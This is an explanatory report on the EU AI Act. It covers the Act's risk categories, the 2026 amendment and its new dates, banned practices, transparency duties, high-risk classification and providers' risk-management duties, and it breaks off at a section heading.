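# Risk-Based Obligations in the EU AI Act: How Risk Decides What Providers and Deployers of AI Must Do

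## What does the AI Act regulate, and what does it mean by risk?

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), officially Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates the sale and use of artificial intelligence in the EU. As a regulation, it binds companies and public bodies directly, without each member state first having to pass its own law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit, signed it on 13 June 2024, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The same institutions later amended it through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI or the 2026 amendment.

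The legislators had two aims. The first was a single market. Some member states had begun to consider their own AI rules, and differing national laws would have made it harder to sell the same system across borders. The Act therefore sets common duties and bars national governments from adding restrictions unless it expressly allows them, as it does for rules that protect workers better. The second aim was a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview page, gives the example of a rejected job applicant who may struggle to show unfair treatment because it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached its result.

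The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The capacity to infer distinguishes AI systems from other software. A program that has learned from past hiring which CVs to favour therefore meets the definition, but a payroll program that only executes rules written by people does not. A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, which developers can build into many different systems.

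### Whom the Act binds

Duties under the AI Act depend on role, and a CV-sorting program can illustrate the main roles. If a company in California develops the program and markets it in the EU under its own name, that company is the provider. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the official definitions, also defines a company as a provider if it has someone else develop a system and then markets it under its own brand. A provider can be a public authority, and it doesn't have to charge for the system.

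A firm in Lyon that screens job applications with the program is the deployer, because it uses the system under its own authority. If a company in Rotterdam first puts the program on the EU market under the Californian name, it is the importer. A reseller further down the supply chain is a distributor. The job applicants are affected persons. Article 3 does not define that term, but the duties exist largely for the sake of these people.

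An organisation can be both a provider and a deployer. A bank that builds a credit-scoring system and uses it in its own branches is both, because "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use.

The Commission's 2021 proposal and much of the commentary from those years have "user" where the Act now has "deployer". In these texts, the "user" is the firm in Lyon, not the applicant or a consumer who asks a chatbot for a recipe at home. Someone who uses AI purely for personal, non-professional purposes has no deployer duties.

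The Act applies beyond the EU's borders. Article 2, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws (*EU AI Act*), covers any provider that markets a system or a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the provider is based, and any deployer based in the EU. It also covers providers and deployers abroad if people in the EU use the system's output. This last rule is meant to stop a European company from avoiding the Act by hiring a contractor overseas to run a high-risk system on European data and send back only the results, according to Recital 22, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles.

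The recital refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU, whereas the article has only "used". The difference could matter to a foreign provider whose customer sends a result to the EU without the provider's knowledge. Recitals explain a law but do not create duties, so the article's wider wording presumably prevails, though a court might still use the recital to interpret it.

Some activities fall outside the Act altogether:

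- AI that an organisation markets or uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if the organisation is a private company. If someone later turns the same system to policing or civilian work, the Act applies.
- Systems and models built and put into service solely for scientific research.
- Research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, with the exception of tests in real-world conditions.

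The Act exempts open-source systems unless they are high-risk or fall under its bans or transparency rules.

### Probability, severity and the missing formula

Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. According to recital 5, harm may be material or immaterial, and physical, psychological, societal or economic. The Act contains no formula for combining probability and severity, and no common scale of severity.

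This can matter a good deal when the harms are unlike each other. Take two invented systems, each of which handles 100,000 people a year. A hospital triage tool fails badly for one patient, who dies. A CV-sorting tool wrongly rejects 10,000 applicants, each of whom loses the chance of one interview. The probability of harm per person is 1 in 100,000 at the hospital and 1 in 10 in recruitment. A common shortcut in engineering is to multiply:

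risk = probability × severity

The recruitment harm is 10,000 times as probable, so on this formula the hospital tool is riskier only if a death is more than 10,000 times as bad as a lost interview. Assessors can rank the tools differently and still stay within the legal definition. One who considers a death 5,000 times as bad would rank the recruitment tool higher, while one who considers it 20,000 times as bad would rank the hospital tool higher. A third might not multiply, but look at the worst possible outcome first and rank the hospital tool higher whatever the probabilities.

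The probabilities in that example were known, but Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, argues that for certain AI technologies the probabilities are unknown, which makes "risk" the wrong word. Drawing on the regulation scholar Julia Black, Fry separates risks from deep uncertainties, where nobody can calculate the likelihood or the impact of a bad outcome. EU meat inspection, one of Fry's comparisons, is easier because inspectors can look for particular bacteria such as *Salmonella*. The objection is strongest for new systems with no record of use. Once a program has screened a million CVs, someone can count at least some of its errors.

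### A product-safety law with rights added

The legislators took the Act's basic design from the New Legislative Framework, a set of EU rules from 2008 for products such as toys, lifts and machinery.

1. The legislators write essential requirements, which state what a product must achieve and leave the engineering open.
2. European standards bodies turn these requirements into technical detail. Once the EU's Official Journal has cited such a harmonised standard, a manufacturer that follows it enjoys a presumption of compliance. Following the standard is voluntary, but a manufacturer that goes its own way must prove its case by other means.
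3. The manufacturer checks the product, declares that it conforms and affixes the CE marking. For certain products an independent body must take part in the check.
4. National market surveillance authorities supervise what is on sale, and can order a manufacturer to correct a product or take it off the market.

For most products, no public authority gives permission in advance. The manufacturer vouches that the product meets the essential requirements, and the state checks afterwards. The Act applies the same scheme to high-risk AI systems, with the provider in the manufacturer's place. The essential requirements for these systems cover matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The check before marketing is called the conformity assessment.

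A surgical robot fits this scheme fairly well. Its manufacturer knows it better than anyone else, the harm at issue is physical injury, and a faulty arm is faulty in every hospital. But the Act also protects the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and those fit less well in a law of this type. Recital 48 lists many of them, including privacy, non-discrimination, education, workers' rights and the right to a fair trial.

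The person harmed by an AI system is often not its buyer or operator. A job applicant, for example, has not chosen the CV-sorting program and may not know that it exists. The harm also depends heavily on circumstances the provider does not control. A ranking of candidates may be harmless if a recruiter uses it as a rough guide and reads every application, but unlawful in effect if the employer rejects the bottom half unread. A law concerned with rights therefore has to cover the deployer as well as the provider.

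Risks to fundamental rights are also harder to measure than risks to physical safety. An engineer can test the strength of a lift cable against a number in a standard, but there is no comparable number for how large a gap between the success rates of men and women amounts to discrimination, because the legal answer depends partly on whether the employer can justify the gap. Anyone who writes a technical standard for a recruitment tool, or assesses its risks, therefore has to make value judgments. The Act also goes beyond ordinary product safety in its definition of a serious incident, which covers breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights as well as deaths and damage to property, so a recruitment tool can cause a serious incident without physically hurting anyone.

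### The law fixes the category, reviews fix the measures

Regulators of food, finance and the environment all use the term "risk-based". Fry finds that it covers a family of systems in which some analysis of risk informs the regulator's decisions, but that there is no agreed set of practices. The AI Act uses risk at two levels.

The AI Act sorts AI into four categories: banned practices, high-risk systems, systems with transparency duties only, and everything else. For stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, legislators considered how severe and how likely harm was for whole kinds of use, then wrote a list of high-risk uses. A system's category depends mainly on its intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

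At the lower level, providers and some deployers of high-risk systems must examine the particular system they provide or use. They use these reviews to decide which measures the system needs, such as more testing on certain groups of applicants, a warning in the instructions, or a human check before any rejection is sent.

A provider's review of a system does not generally change the system's category. Suppose the Californian company tests its program and finds that it makes fewer mistakes than experienced recruiters. The program is still high-risk, and the company keeps every duty of a high-risk provider, although it may need fewer measures to meet them. Similarly, a system outside the listed uses does not become high-risk because a company discovers an unexpected hazard in it, even if consumer or product-safety law obliges the company to act. A provider can change a system's category by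 changing its purpose. A program for sorting invoices is in a different category from one for sorting CVs because it does a different job.

The words "in general" allow for a narrow exemption. Under set conditions, a provider may conclude that its system poses no significant risk even though it falls in a listed area. A tool that only spots duplicate applications is one example. The provider must document that assessment before marketing the system and must also register it in an EU database. The Commission can also amend the list as technology changes, but an amendment concerns a kind of use and applies to every provider.

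### What applies now and what is still to come

The Act takes effect in stages, and the 2026 amendment moved the last two.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, duties on staff knowledge of AI ("AI literacy"), the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models, governance rules, most rules on penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency duties; enforcement of the rules already applicable |
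| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that generates intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring (Annex III) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (Annex I) |

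The rules in the first four rows are binding law. The newest ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The rules in the last two rows, which include most of what the Act requires of providers and deployers, do not apply yet. Even when those rules apply, most systems already on the market will stay exempt until their design changes significantly.

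Under the original timetable, the duties for listed uses would have begun on 2 August 2026 and those for regulated products a year later. The amendment delayed them by sixteen and twelve months respectively. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council approved the amendment on 29 June. The presidents of the two institutions signed the text on 8 July, and the Official Journal published it on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first original deadline.

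In the preamble to the amendment, the European Union gives two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards and other guidance were late, and so were the national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment. The legislators thought that keeping the old date would have raised the cost of compliance more than was justified.

The history of the standards supports the first reason. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing with updates to October 2026, the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to deliver standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management at AI providers, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. The second reason is more awkward, because the governments that approved the postponement in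 the Council were themselves responsible for setting up the national authorities.

The legislators asked the Commission to have supporting measures ready in good time, but the new dates apply even if those measures are late. If the remaining standards are delayed again, providers of recruitment software will still have to comply from 2 December 2027 and show by other means that they do.

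## Which risk category does a system fall into, and what duties follow?

Duties under the AI Act depend on a system's category, so a provider has to classify its system before it can work out what the law requires. The four categories also differ in what triggers them and in the maximum fine.

| Category | Trigger | Provider's duties | Deployer's duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited (Article 5) | One of nine banned practices, such as social scoring | Not to market the system or put it into service | Not to use AI for the practice | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
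| High-risk (Article 6) | A safety role in certain regulated products, or a use listed in Annex III | Risk management, technical documentation, conformity assessment, post-market monitoring (from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028) | Use according to the instructions, human oversight, and for some a fundamental rights impact assessment (same dates) | €15 million or 3% |
| Transparency duties (Article 50) | The system converses with people, generates content, recognises emotions or sorts people by biometric data | Let people know they are dealing with AI; mark generated content | Tell people about emotion recognition and biometric sorting; disclose deepfakes and some AI-written texts | €15 million or 3% |
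| No specific duties | Everything else | AI literacy only | AI literacy only | No EU-wide ceiling |

Article 99, reproduced as amended in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, sets the ceilings on fines. For most companies the limit is the higher of the two figures, so a group with a turnover of €2 billion risks up to €140 million for a banned practice. For small and medium-sized enterprises the limit is the lower figure. The 2026 amendment extended this relief to small mid-caps (companies that have just outgrown that size), except for banned practices. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million therefore risks up to €3 million for breaching a high-risk duty and up to €35 million for a banned practice. A company that gives the authorities misleading information in reply to a request risks up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

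Authorities set each fine case by case, considering how many people the breach affected and how badly, whether it was deliberate, and what the company did to limit the damage. Each member state decides how far its authorities may fine public bodies.

Article 99 sets maximum fines for breaches of particular articles, but these do not include Article 4 (AI literacy) or Article 27 (the fundamental rights impact assessment). Member states must still provide penalties for any infringement, so the penalties for neglecting these two duties may vary by country. The AI Office, which supervises some systems directly, can fine the companies it supervises for breaching any applicable provision, up to the €15 million or 3% limit.

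A system can belong to more than one category. The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban does not cover a shop that uses a system to gauge customers' moods from their faces, but that system is on the high-risk list, and the shop must also tell customers about it. The duty to tell customers already applies, and the high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027.

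Providers and deployers have a duty to support AI literacy in every risk category. AI literacy is roughly the skills and knowledge people need to use AI in an informed way. Until July 2026, providers and deployers had to ensure, as best they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of it. They now have to take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The measures must still take account of what staff already know, where they use the system and on whom. A recruiter who uses ranking software presumably needs to learn more about its errors than a colleague who uses AI to tidy up meeting notes.

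In a recital to the amendment, EU legislators justify loosening the AI literacy duty by citing the burden on smaller companies. They also call AI literacy a strategic priority in the same recital.

### The banned practices

The European Commission lists nine banned practices on its overview page. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025:

- manipulating or deceiving people in ways that cause significant harm
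- exploiting people's age, disability or social situation in ways that cause such harm
- social scoring, in which people suffer unjustified or unrelated disadvantages because of a rating of their behaviour or character
- predicting that an individual will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits
- building facial recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping of the internet or CCTV footage
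- emotion recognition in workplaces and educational institutions
- using biometric data to deduce characteristics such as race, political opinions or sexual orientation
- real-time biometric identification by the police in public places, with narrow exceptions

The ninth ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, made without their explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic material, regardless of consent.

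The recitals explain some of the boundaries. The ban on intimate images covers a realistic body in an absurd setting, but not a cartoonish picture. Removing clothing from an existing intimate photograph counts as "manipulating" it in the legal sense, but only brightening it does not. For child sexual abuse material, the ban does not apply where national law recognises a defence, for example for criminal investigators or for testers who check whether a system complies. A company that wants to run such tests therefore has to know the criminal law of the country it works in.

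The Act treats providers and deployers differently here. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the material, so a travel agency that edits holiday pictures with a badly protected tool does nothing unlawful. A provider breaks it in either of two situations:

- Making such material is the system's intended purpose, as with a "nudification" app.
- The system was built for something else, but such material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result that users can obtain without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

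Whether a provider can lawfully market a general image generator or photo editor depends on the provider's review of its own product. Suppose a company sells an app that shows people in different clothes. Its testers upload photographs of consenting colleagues and ask for less and less clothing, using plain words, slang and several languages. If the app keeps refusing, the company has evidence that nude images are not a reproducible result, or that its safeguards work. If the testers regularly get realistic nudes, the company must add safeguards before it can lawfully put the app on the market. The recitals mention cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. The company must also act if users later report misuse.

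Here the test result can decide whether the company may sell the product at all, whereas a bad result for a high-risk system leads to more measures but doesn't change its category. The transitional exemption for older high-risk systems does not apply to the bans.

It is unclear how good the safeguards must be. Under the article, they must "reliably prevent" the material and correct observed or reported misuse. Under recital 12, they are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. Neither text gives a tolerable failure rate. An app that produces one nude in 100,000 hostile attempts might pass the recital's test and fail a strict reading of the article. It is also unclear what counts as a significant technical modification. If a user can disable a freely downloadable model's filter by deleting one line of code, the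 change would be hard to call significant. But under the recital, authorities should also consider how the provider released the system when they judge what corrective measures are reasonable.

The ban probably affects private users less. Someone who makes such an image of an acquaintance purely for personal use may not be a deployer under the Act, though criminal law can still apply to them. The ban is aimed mainly at the companies that supply the tools.

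### Duties of openness

Article 50 addresses a different danger, that people do not know AI is involved. Its duties have applied since 2 August 2026, and the European Commission has adopted guidelines on them. The duties depend on what a system does, so a provider cannot avoid them by showing that its system is harmless.

Under the current text, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, a provider whose system converses with people must design it so that they know they are dealing with AI. The provider can omit the notice where this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. A provider whose system generates text, images, audio or video must also mark the output in a form that software can detect. The marking must be as effective and robust as technically feasible. A tool that only assists with standard editing, such as a spell-checker,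 is exempt from the marking requirement. The grace period for older systems has ended.

Deployers must tell people when they use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them. They must also disclose deepfakes, which are AI-made images, audio or video that could pass for authentic. For evidently artistic or satirical works, they need only disclose the deepfake in a way that does not spoil the work.

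The rule for text is narrower, covering only text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. It does not apply if a human has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper can therefore print an AI-drafted article without a label if an editor has checked it and the publisher takes editorial responsibility, but a website that posts automated summaries of council meetings without human review must label them.

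Article 50 also has exceptions for systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime. Its duties apply in addition to any high-risk duties. For example, a recruitment chatbot that interviews and ranks applicants must already identify itself as AI, and its provider and deployer will also have the high-risk duties from December 2027.

### Testing for high-risk status

A provider can establish whether its system is high-risk by asking these questions in order:

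1. Is it an AI system as the Act defines one? If not, the Act's high-risk rules do not apply, even if the software makes automated decisions about people.
2. What is its intended purpose?
3. Is it a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU product law covers and that an outside body has to check (Article 6(1) and Annex I)? If so, it is high-risk.
4. Does its purpose match a use listed in Annex III (Article 6(2))? If so, it is high-risk unless the provider can rely on an exemption.
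5. Does the exemption in Article 6(3) apply?

The European Commission had until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on these questions. It missed the deadline and on 19 May released a consultation draft, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). According to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, the Commission extended the consultation by a month to 23 July and promised to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026. It had not published them by early December.

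Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard still expects national market surveillance authorities to follow them. The Act itself provides a basis for this, since Article 80 requires an authority reviewing a provider's claim to the Article 6(3) exemption to apply the Commission's guidelines along with the legal conditions. A provider that departs from the guidelines should therefore document good reasons for doing so.

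### Why a disclaimer is not enough

A provider determines its system's intended purpose, so it has some control over the risk category and a reason to describe the system in a way that avoids high-risk status. The draft guidelines limit that control in two ways.

A hypothetical office assistant built on a large language model has terms of service that forbid use in recruitment, but its product page shows a manager asking it to pick the five best applicants from a folder of CVs. Under the draft, the system is high-risk, because a provider cannot rely on a ban in its terms when its examples or marketing promote the banned use. The provider has to state the limits clearly and concretely, and keep to them in all its materials.

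Under the draft, the assistant is also high-risk if the provider never mentions recruitment but advertises it as suitable for any task in the company. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission considers those uses part of the system's intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Many general assistants now on sale could fit that description.

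The Commission's position on this second case is open to challenge. Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as the use for which the provider intends the system, as specified in its materials, and a provider that has never mentioned recruitment can argue that it has not specified that use. The draft separates intended use from reasonably foreseeable misuse, yet it partly relies on foreseeability to decide what the provider intended. But a provider that advertises a tool for "any task" has used a description that covers ranking applicants, and without a rule like the Commission's, providers could most easily avoid the high-risk category by describing their systems vaguely. The Commission's reading seems strong for providers that advertise a tool for any task, and weaker for those that merely fail to list exclusions.

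A provider can avoid this result by properly excluding high-risk uses. If a customer uses the assistant to rank applicants anyway, the customer may take on the provider's duties under Article 25.

### The product route

Annex I lists EU product laws, which cover toys, lifts, medical devices, pressure equipment, gas appliances, cars and aircraft, among other products. An AI system is high-risk by this route only if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a safety component of a product covered by one of these laws, or be such a product itself, as software that reads X-rays can be. Second, the product law must require a third-party conformity assessment, which is a check by an independent body. These conditions apply whether the AI is built in or supplied separately as an update, add-on or remote service.

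Most of the difficulty lies in the term "safety component". The legislators considered the 2024 definition too unclear and feared that it would make too many systems high-risk, so they added to it in 2026. A component now qualifies on either of two grounds:

- It fulfils a safety function, which means that its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property.
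- Its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of persons or property.

The amendment also lists functions that do not make a system a safety component: user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience and quality control, as long as they are unrelated to safety. But a system with one of these functions is still a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety.

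The European Commission illustrates the rule in its draft guidelines with two household heating systems. One optimises combustion in a gas appliance to save energy. It has no safety function, but it is still a safety component if the appliance's design means that a failure of the AI could release carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or fire. The other system learns a family's habits and adjusts the heating schedule. If it fails, the family is cold or pays more for energy. It is not a safety component, because the Commission does not count discomfort or purely financial loss as danger.

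The gas optimiser example shows that a provider needs to know the appliance, not just the sales brochure, to classify its system. If a separate mechanical valve cuts off the gas whenever combustion goes wrong, a failure of the AI might endanger nobody, and the same software might not qualify as a safety component. The Commission requires more than a theoretical possibility of failure, but sets no probability threshold. Even if the optimiser qualifies, it is high-risk only if the law on gas appliances requires a third-party assessment of the product.

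Maintenance software is another borderline case. The Commission counts a system as having a safety function if it detects wear in parts whose failure could hurt someone. Software that warns of worn lift brakes would therefore be a safety component even though it never controls the lift, but software that checks the polish on the lift's wall panels would not.

The amended text leaves it unclear whether optimisation software is a safety component if its failure could endanger only property. The definition in Article 3(14) covers danger to "persons or property", but the new paragraph that brings such software back into the category refers only to "health and safety". For example, a fault in an energy-saving system could ruin the contents of an unstaffed cold store without hurting anyone. The Commission could clarify its view in the final guidelines, but the May draft appeared before the legislators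 had adopted the amendment.

Under another 2026 change, the AI in a product is not high-risk if the product needs a third-party assessment solely because of risks that do not affect health or safety, such as radio interference. Many smart home devices should stay out of the high-risk category for this reason or because their AI has no bearing on safety.

The duties for a high-risk product depend on whether it falls under Section A or Section B of Annex I. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, the Act's own requirements mostly do not apply directly. The EU writes corresponding requirements into the product laws instead. The amendment moved machinery to Section B, so the Machinery Regulation will set the AI duties for the maker of an industrial robot with a high-risk AI component. The Commission must add these duties in time for 2 August 2028. For products that remain in Section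 A, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where providers can skip some of the Act's requirements because product law already gives equivalent protection.

### The listed uses

Annex III lists uses in eight areas. The list in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, which reproduces the text as amended in July 2026, can be condensed as follows:

- Biometrics: identifying people at a distance, categorising them by sensitive characteristics, and recognising emotions. Confirming that someone is who they claim to be, as when a phone unlocks, does not count.
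- Critical infrastructure: safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.
- Education: deciding on admission, evaluating learning, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and detecting cheating in tests.
- Employment: placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications, evaluating candidates, deciding on promotion or dismissal, allocating tasks by behaviour or personality, and monitoring performance.
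- Essential services: eligibility for public benefits, credit scoring, pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance, and the ranking of emergency calls and patients. Detecting financial fraud does not count.
- Law enforcement: assessing who may become a victim or offender, lie detection, evaluating evidence, and profiling during investigations.
- Migration and border control: lie detection, assessing the risks posed by travellers, examining asylum and visa applications, and identifying people. Checking travel documents does not count.
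- Justice and democracy: helping judges to research and apply the law, and influencing how people vote. Software that only organises a campaign's logistics does not count.

A system has to match a listed use, not just operate in the same area. A program that draws up a school's timetable, for example, operates in education but does none of the listed things. Similarly, the list includes systems that price health insurance but not those that price car insurance.

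In police software, high-risk uses can be close to banned ones. The Act bans systems that predict that a person will offend based solely on a profile. A system that assesses the same risk partly on other grounds, such as verified facts about past crimes, is high-risk and lawful if its provider and the police meet their duties. A provider of such software therefore has to establish what its system bases predictions on before it can tell whether it may sell the system.

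### The exemption for minor tasks

Some systems on the list do work too minor to justify the high-risk duties. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The exemption applies where the system meets any of four conditions, which the Act's recitals illustrate:

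- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type.
- It improves the result of work a human has already completed, for example by polishing the language of a finished text.
- It detects patterns in past decisions or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human's earlier assessment without proper human review. A tool could flag that a teacher has marked some pupils unusually harshly.
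- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as translating the documents in a file.

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it would otherwise qualify for an exemption. Profiling, a term taken from EU data protection law, means using automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their reliability, finances or performance at work.

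The CV-sorting program from California evaluates applicants, so it does not qualify for the exemption even if the recruiter in Lyon reads every application. If the company also sold a simpler tool that copied job titles, dates and qualifications from CVs into a table, that tool would not evaluate anyone, and its work could count as a narrow procedural or preparatory task. If the company then added a column with a suitability score for each applicant, the tool would be profiling people and would become high-risk.

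Article 6(3) can be read as exempting any system that meets one of the four conditions, or as also requiring the provider to show that the system poses no significant risk. The difference would matter if the simpler tool often dropped foreign qualifications, so that recruiters overlooked immigrants who have the right degree. The tool would be exempt under the first reading because it still performs a narrow task, but not under the second, because it may do serious harm. The second reading fits the article's opening words better. A cautious provider would document both that the system meets a condition and that it poses no significant risk.

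Providers can use the exemption only for systems on the Annex III list, not for those that are high-risk by the product route. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its assessment, register the system, and give the assessment to an authority on request.

The 2026 amendment reduced the information providers must register. They no longer have to summarise their reasons or name the member states where they offer the system, but they must still state which of the four conditions they rely on. A rejected applicant who looks up a tool can therefore learn that its provider thinks it performs a narrow procedural task, but not why. Only the authorities can demand the full assessment.

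### How the lists can change

Parliament and the Council had to pass a new regulation to add the ninth ban. Adding a high-risk use is quicker, because Article 7 lets the Commission add one to Annex III if it belongs to one of the eight existing areas and poses at least as much risk as the uses already listed. Parliament or the Council can block the change within three months, and either can extend that period by another three.

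The criteria the Commission must consider go well beyond probability and severity. They include:

- how autonomously the system acts, and whether a human can override it
- whether it has already caused harm or given rise to significant concerns
- how many people it could affect, and whether it would hit one group disproportionately
- whether affected persons can opt out, and how much power the deployer has over them
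- whether anyone can easily correct or reverse the outcome
- how large and how likely the benefits are

The Act bars the Commission from treating an outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible, even if it could be reversed in practice, as when a rejected applicant could get a second interview a week later. But Article 7 assigns no weights to reversibility or its other criteria, so the Commission has much the same freedom in ranking kinds of use as a provider has in ranking the risks of a single system.

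The Commission can add a system to the list only if it falls within one of the eight existing areas, and this limit matters more than the criteria. Car insurance pricing could perhaps be added as an essential private service. But a companion chatbot that only offers conversation fits none of the areas, so only the legislators could add it, however much harm it did.

The Commission can also remove a use if it no longer poses significant risks and its removal would not lower the overall level of protection. It can change the four conditions for exemption too. It may add or modify a condition if concrete and reliable evidence shows that more systems are harmless, but it must delete one if such evidence shows that protection requires the deletion.

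Article 7 is in the part of the Act that the amendment postponed, so the Commission apparently cannot use it to change Annex III before 2 December 2027.

### When an authority disagrees with the provider

Because a provider that exempts its own system has an interest in the outcome, Article 80 lets a market surveillance authority overrule it (European Commission, *Article 80*). If the authority has sufficient reason to think that an exempted system is high-risk, it must evaluate the classification. If it finds that the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to bring the system into compliance and can set a deadline. If the system is also used outside the authority's own country, the authority informs the Commission and the other member states. The provider must take corrective action for all affected systems it has made available in the EU.

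If the provider does not take adequate action in time, it faces a fine, and the authority can restrict the system or take it off the market. A provider that misclassified its system to avoid the high-risk requirements is liable to a fine for that alone. An honest mistake, if corrected promptly, is therefore much cheaper than deliberate misclassification. The authority may find it hard to tell the two apart, and the assessment the provider wrote before marketing the system is likely to be important evidence.

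artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 80* gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the procedure applies. In practice it has nothing to work on yet, because the exemption it polices does not apply until December 2027.

The procedure also covers only providers that accept that their system is on the Annex III list but claim the exemption. A company that decides its system was never on the list does not have to document an assessment under Article 6 or register the system. An authority can still pursue the company under its general powers, but the system will not be in the EU database, so the authority will probably have to learn of it from a complaint, a competitor or its own inspections.

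## How must a provider assess and reduce risk?

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to establish a risk management system, put it into practice, document it and maintain it throughout the AI system's life. This requirement does not apply before 2 December 2027.

Other articles require specific safeguards for every high-risk system, including suitable training data, automatic logs, human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy. Schuett (2022), in *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, describes Article 9 as a backup to these. A system can have all the safeguards and still endanger people, so the provider must look for the remaining risks and take further measures. The paper analyses the 2021 proposal, but the final Article 9 keeps most of the proposed structure.

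A risk management system is a set of policies, procedures and instructions, not a piece of software. On Schuett's reading, a provider has implemented it only when the relevant employees understand what the company expects of them and do it. Providers that already manage risks under other EU laws, as banks do, may add the new duties to their existing procedures.

### Finding and sizing the risks

The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 9*, lists four steps:

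1. Identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when the system serves its intended purpose.
2. Estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge from intended use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse.
3. Evaluate any other risks that appear in the data from post-market monitoring, which is the provider's planned tracking of the system after release.
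4. Adopt appropriate and targeted measures against the risks.

The Act does not define "known" or "foreseeable". Schuett suggests that a risk is known if the harm has already occurred somewhere or is certain to occur. A provider could not plead ignorance of something it could have learned with reasonable effort, for example from a public database of AI incidents. A risk is foreseeable if it has not yet caused harm but can already be identified. Schuett's rule of thumb is that the worse the possible harm, the more effort a provider must put into looking for it. The legislators later added "reasonably" before "foreseeable", which confirms that the search has a limit but does not specify that limit.

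The company with the CV-sorting program might begin with past cases in which hiring software disadvantaged women, then ask who else its program could disadvantage, such as people with foreign degrees or long illnesses. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) describes several catalogues of risks that help with this, including one by Slattery and colleagues that sorts risks by cause and by subject, such as discrimination, privacy or misinformation. A provider can use a catalogue as a reminder to check for discrimination, but can't learn from it whether its own program discriminates.

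In the second step, the provider estimates the probability and severity of each harm and decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must include reasonably foreseeable misuse. An obvious example is a recruiter who ignores the instructions and rejects every applicant below a certain score without reading their applications. The provider considers unforeseeable misuse only in the third step, if monitoring data show that it happens.

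The fourth step has a drafting flaw because it refers only to risks identified in the first step, which covers intended use. Read alone, it would require a provider to evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse but not to address them. However, Article 9(5) refers to risks "identified and evaluated" in any of the steps, and under recital 65 providers are also expected to act on foreseeable misuse. A provider should therefore assume that it must address those risks too.

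After taking measures, the provider estimates the remaining risk, called the residual risk. If it is still too high, the provider has to do more. Schuett concludes that the provider must stop developing or supplying the system if no measure brings the risk down to an acceptable level. Article 9 doesn't state this outright, but it is hard to read the requirement any other way. Schuett considers two rounds of this process the minimum, one during development and one before deployment.

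Throughout, the provider must consider whether the system is likely to have an adverse impact on people under 18 and, as appropriate, on other vulnerable groups. The CV program, for example, might rank 16-year-old apprenticeship applicants with almost no work history. Article 9 prescribes no particular measure for them, but a provider that sells the program for apprenticeships and has tested it only on adults' CVs could hardly claim to have considered its effect on minors.

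### Which risks the provider may leave out

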